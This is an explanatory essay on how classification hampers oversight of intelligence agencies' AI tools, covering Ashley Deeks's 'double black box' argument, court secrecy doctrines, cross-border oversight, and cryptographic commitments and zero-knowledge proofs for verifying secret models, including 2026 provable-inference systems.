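Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that classification and the opacity of AI make each other worse. In her Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, which preceded her 2025 book of the same name, she describes national security decision-making as one black box and AI as a second inside it. Congress and the courts already struggle to check classified decisions. If officials base those decisions on AI, even the officials may not fully understand them. This makes it harder to tell whether a decision was lawful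 or sensible and who was at fault, and easier for the government to avoid giving reasons.

According to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, which also sets out Deeks's views, secrecy reduces the number of people who work on a policy before a decision, which can make the policy worse, and helps officials conceal their mistakes afterwards. Deeks's example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, in which the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. Congress would probably not have authorised force in Vietnam so broadly if more of its members had known the truth.

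Most of Deeks's remedies are procedural, because people agree on procedures more easily than on bans. Congress could pass a framework law, modelled on the rules for covert action, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI (Handrinos, 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, reporting a lecture by Deeks). Congress could also create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and the executive could set up a process for several departments to review risky tools. Deeks also looks to allies, state governments and technology companies, which sometimes know about secret programmes and have some influence over them. She doubts that treaties would help much, since countries could hardly enforce them.

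Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reviewed the book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). Patel objects that the covert action model assumes separate, identifiable operations, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce many results. Congress would have to decide which results it wanted to hear about, and its members may lack the expertise to judge what they were told. This is a real difficulty, but Congress could ask for notice of each new high-risk use and for yearly error rates, rather than individual results.

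Patel also doubts that companies will restrain agencies while lobbying for more AI in national security. Deeks has moved towards this view. At a panel on the book, she said that technology companies had become less interested in ethics since she began writing, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a counterexample, though it also showed what a company risks by insisting on limits.

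At the same panel, Martin Lederman of Georgetown University asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, is fundamentally different from the confidential techniques that agencies already use. A model is at least easier to test than an officer's judgment. But AI is often inaccurate in target discovery, where most alerts may be wrong.

Deeks's metaphor therefore fits outsiders better than inspectors. A journalist can see neither the file nor the model, while an inspector with full access can see the file and measure the model's errors. The inspector's main question is whether she really has full access.

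### Fewer testers and divided logs

Before an agency uses an algorithm, secrecy limits how many people can test it. In comments to the American privacy board, EPIC (2024) asked whether the testers of intelligence AI were independent, held security clearances and had the right technical background. Few people meet all three conditions. Suppose a country has 300 specialists who could properly test a target discovery model. If a third of them would work for the government and half of those pass vetting, 50 remain, and the agencies probably employ most of them already.

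Some suitable people also choose to stay away. Murray and colleagues note that human rights lawyers and campaigners may fear that an oversight body would use them to whitewash what the state does. To build trust, Murray and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between oversight staff and outside critics.

Secrecy also removes opposing arguments, because critics cannot challenge criteria they have not seen. Privacy International, for example, had to extrapolate from speeches and foreign practice when it studied British agencies' AI. Murray and colleagues found a partial solution when they gave workshop participants hypothetical cases and heard markedly different opinions. An oversight body could ask outsiders whether an agency should score every air passenger with a tool whose alerts are wrong 96 times in 100. It would not have to reveal whether such a tool exists. This method costs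 little and brings in new arguments, but it cannot show that a real tool has the assumed error rate.

While an algorithm is in use, secrecy can hide misuse by dividing the evidence. Agencies split their most sensitive information into compartments, and staff can read only the ones they need, which limits the damage a spy can do. Suppose an officer looks up his former wife 12 times in a month, three times in each of four compartments. Software that alerts inspectors after ten searches for one person will not flag him if it checks each compartment separately.

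An agency could solve this by replacing each name in the logs with a code that is the same in every compartment. An inspector could then count searches across all four compartments without reading the files. But a combined log would be very valuable to a foreign spy, so the agency would have to guard it at least as carefully as the data.

Even officials who coordinate the agencies may not have an overview of what they do. EPIC cites a partly declassified report on commercial data that American agencies buy. The report found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not know how much data the agencies collected, what kinds they bought or what they did with it. Poor record-keeping probably explains this as much as secrecy does.

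### State secrets and "neither confirm nor deny"

After an algorithm is used, secrecy can prevent a person from learning about an alert or proving that she has standing to sue. Even if she does both, the government may be able to end her case.

In the United States, the government can use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. The head of a department formally tells the court that disclosing the evidence would endanger national security. If the judge accepts this claim, neither side can use the evidence. The judge must then dismiss the case if it cannot continue safely without that evidence.

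In *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA*, secrecy prevented the courts from deciding whether a surveillance programme was lawful. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2015 over the programme, called Upstream. It argued that the agency was copying and searching its communications as they crossed the internet's main cables. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the foundation had enough evidence of standing to proceed, but dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing how the programme worked. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2023.

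A claim about a secret algorithm would face the same problem. The agency's best defence might be that its model is accurate and that analysts check every alert, but it would need secret evidence to show this. The privilege therefore protects an agency whether or not it has been careful.

British agencies usually "neither confirm nor deny" claims about their operations, and American agencies can often respond to requests for records in the same way. The policy also covers people whom an agency has never watched. If an agency told innocent people that it had no interest in them, anyone who received no such answer would know that it was interested in them. Members of a terrorist cell could each ask the agency and learn whether an algorithm had flagged them.

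The Investigatory Powers Tribunal worked around the policy of neither confirming nor denying in *Liberty and Others v. GCHQ*. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, campaign groups complained that GCHQ was intercepting communications in bulk and receiving intercepted material from the NSA. GCHQ would not confirm or deny much of this, so the Tribunal asked whether the conduct would be lawful if the allegations were true. During the case the government disclosed a summary of its internal rules on material from the NSA. In February 2015 the Tribunal ruled that the arrangements for receiving this material had been unlawful before the disclosure, because the public could not have known what the safeguards were.

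This result was useful because it forced disclosure of some of the rules without identifying a target. But a tribunal that works from assumed facts depends on the claimants' guesses. If they assume a model is wrong half the time and it is actually wrong 96 times in 100, the tribunal may approve something it would otherwise have rejected. It should privately check that the assumed error rate is close to the real one.

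### The third-party rule in practice

The third-party rule limited the German parliament's investigation of the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service. The BND had searched communications with selectors supplied by the NSA, and in 2015 it emerged that some of them concerned European governments and companies. A parliamentary committee of inquiry asked for the list of selectors that the BND had rejected. The government refused because the United States had not agreed to disclosure, and instead appointed a retired federal judge, Kurt Graulich, to read the list and report on it.

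In October 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal to disclose the list, reasoning that Germany did not have sole authority over it and that disclosure might damage cooperation with the United States. The committee received Graulich's report but not the list, so it could not check his conclusions.

The same court was much stricter in its May 2020 judgment on the BND's foreign surveillance. It held that the state must not let the third-party rule obstruct independent legal oversight. One way to prevent this is to agree with partners that the oversight body counts as part of the receiving state, not as a third party. This approach is better because an agency could otherwise put an activity out of an inspector's reach by doing it with a partner. A partner may share less as a result, but it already trusts the agency's own staff with the material, and a few cleared inspectors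 add little risk.

Before an agency accepts a partner's model, it should settle with the partner whether the inspector can see the model's test results. If the inspector first asks for them three years later, the partner has little reason to agree.

National oversight bodies also struggle to follow data across borders. Vieth and Wetzling found in 2019 that most could not check whether and how their agencies shared data with foreign services, and had no control over how those services used it. Algorithms make this worse because one country can supply the data, another can run the model and a third can act on the alert, so inspectors in each country may find nothing wrong there.

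Oversight bodies have begun to cooperate. In 2018, bodies from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland issued a joint statement after each had examined how its own country's services exchanged data on foreign fighters. They could compare methods but could not share classified findings. Two bodies could improve on this modestly by agreeing on the same questions and sampling method, inspecting their own agencies in the same month and publishing their answers side by side. This would respect the third-party rule, but neither body could follow an individual alert from beginning to end.

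### Giving a few people access

The most direct way for an oversight body to deal with classification is to employ its own cleared technical staff, who, unlike outsiders, can test the actual model on the actual data. The body has to pay their salaries and wait for long vetting, and staff who work only with the agencies may come to share the agencies' outlook. Part-time advisers are cheaper. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a panel of such advisers, but Bernard Silverman, the statistician who then chaired it, wrote in a preface to Vieth and Wetzling's report that it met the need for technical advice only "in small part".

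A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who represents the interests of someone excluded from secret hearings. In Britain, she can read the secret evidence and challenge it in court, but once she has seen it, she normally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. For example, an innocent man flagged as a courier may be the only one who knows that he lives in the same block as the suspect. If his advocate cannot ask him, she may never find that explanation for the flag.

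The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case about detention without trial. It held that detainees must receive enough information about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. It might be enough to tell the supposed courier that the case against him is based on where his phone has been. That would reveal something about the method, but far less than disclosing the model's full criteria.

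Since 2015 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has had a list of outside advisers, who represent no client and may include technical experts, to help it with new or significant legal questions. How much they can help depends on the information they are given. Deeks expects the court to ask for a model's training data and error rates when agencies seek permission to watch individuals. Patel is less sure, and notes that Congress could require agencies to provide them. A legal requirement seems safer, because a judge may not think to ask.

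Publishing summaries of classified reports lets more people see the results. Patel notes that Congress required the government to consider declassifying the surveillance court's important opinions, and the public has since learned much about programmes that had been secret for years. She proposed the same treatment for opinions on AI and for the lists of high-impact systems that agencies had to keep under the 2024 memorandum. Trump has since replaced that memorandum, so her proposal for the lists now needs either a new policy or an act of Congress. Summaries are also easy to fill with general statements about respect for the law, so they should at least include what the reviewer tested, how many faults the tests found and whether the agency corrected them.

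Publishing statistics is the method that requires the fewest resources. The government disclosed that Section 702 surveillance targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024, which shows the scale of the surveillance but not its accuracy. An agency could publish broad ranges for its algorithms, such as 10,000 to 20,000 alerts a year, of which between 2 and 5 per cent proved correct. An opponent could not work out the algorithms' criteria from these figures. Very small numbers are riskier, because if an agency reported exactly one successful alert in a year, a group that had just lost a member might guess how the agency had found him.

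### Committing to a secret rule

Cryptography can let an agency show that it followed a rule without revealing the rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and his co-authors, proposed this for automated decisions in general. Their method uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a watchlist model, the method would have four steps.

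1. **Seal the rule.** The agency takes the exact code of the model, *R*, and a long random number, *k*. It puts both through a hash function *H*, a public formula that turns any file into a short string, and publishes the result, *A* = *H*(*k*, *R*). Nobody can work out the model from *A*, and the agency cannot in practice find a different model that gives the same string.
2. **Seal each case.** When the model scores a traveller, the agency makes a second commitment, *B*, to her records and a third, *C*, to the result.
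3. **Prove that they match.** The agency produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model sealed in *A*, applied to the records sealed in *B*, gives the result sealed in *C*. Anyone can check the proof without opening the envelopes.
4. **Open them if necessary.** If the traveller complains, a court can order the agency to hand over the model, the records and the random numbers. The court recomputes the three strings to make sure that nobody has changed anything.

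Many proofs of the kind used in the third step rely on software that rewrites the calculation as equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. The two sides are identical if the agency did every step correctly and different if it cheated anywhere. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. The checker picks a point at random from *q* possibilities and compares the two sides there, so a false calculation passes with a probability of at most *d*/*q*. With *d* = 100 and *q* = 2¹²⁴, that is less than 1 in 10³⁵. Extra random numbers disguise the values at that point so that they reveal nothing about the model or the traveller.

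The same tools can prove that a rule has a particular property, for example that a person's score would not change if the records gave a different sex. They also work for software that makes random choices, such as a language model, as long as the agency derives those choices from a starting number that it did not pick alone. Otherwise, it could rerun the model until it got the answer it wanted.

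*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies these ideas to governments, proposing a public record system that would let anyone check that officials had followed secret rules in handling secret data. Officials could not backdate entries and would have to account for deletions. Such a record would have been useful in the MI5 case, where nobody outside the service knew it had kept data too long.

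A valid proof still leaves important questions open:

- It does not show that the rule is lawful. An agency could commit to a rule that flags everyone of one religion and prove perfectly that it had applied it.
- It does not show that the data is true. If a database gives a traveller the wrong date of birth, the proof confirms only that the model used the wrong date.
- It does not show that the agency used no other model. Other departments could help here by refusing to act on any alert that came without a valid proof.
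- It does not show that the agency wrote the rule fairly. Officials who want to watch a certain journalist could look up her journeys and write a rule that happens to match them. Committing to the rule before the data arrives prevents this, but an agency often already holds the data.

An agency could also seal a meaningless file or lose the random number. The overseer would then know something was wrong but not what, so the law should let a court assume that the missing rule would have counted against the agency.

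### How far proofs for AI models had come by late 2026

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 1,000-token summary would take about a month.

Two systems published in November 2026 are thousands of times faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, about 44 tokens a second. FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic and industry partners, handles about 110 tokens a second on one processor with a model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

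| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times the computing time | About 72 to 94 times the processor time |
| Time to check a proof | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 17 seconds for 1,024 tokens |
| Hides the model's parameters | No | Yes |
| What a standard proof covers | The whole reply, including random choices | One token of the reply |

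Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a model's parameters, so Sable would be unsuitable for publishing proofs about a secret model. FlashProve hides the parameters but not the model's general design. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the parameters, and that the prototype does not prevent this. A company might accept that risk, but an agency whose opponents include foreign intelligence services probably should not.

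Both systems also need a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, since ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. Solberg found that the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies fully matched the choices of FlashProve's version. An agency would therefore have to use the whole-number version in its daily work, because a proof about that version would not be reliable evidence about a report written with the ordinary one.

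The proof software can also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers checked the mathematics with a program called Lean, but according to Help Net Security, they do not promise that their paper, the protocol they checked and the working code all agree.

Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving the operations the paper covered took 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so a proof that an agency never trained a large model on forbidden data is still a long way off.

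Target discovery may be an easier case, because a model that scores travel records can be very small. Suppose it computes 200 numbers for each of 50 million people, or 10 billion in all. Solberg's longest proof covered about 600 billion numbers in 398 seconds. Proving a whole run therefore looks feasible, although hiding the model and the records would require more computation. No intelligence agency is publicly known to have tried it.

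A cleared inspector has less use for such a proof, since she can run the model again. It would be more useful to people who are not allowed to see the model, such as a judge in open court or a partner country's oversight body. A supplier could also use one to show that the model in use is the one the agency tested, without handing over the model's parameters.

Plain commitments do not need this new technology. An agency could send its oversight body a new string every time engineers changed a model or its alert threshold, at almost no cost. If a reviewer later received a model that did not match the string on record on the day of an alert, she would know it was the wrong version.
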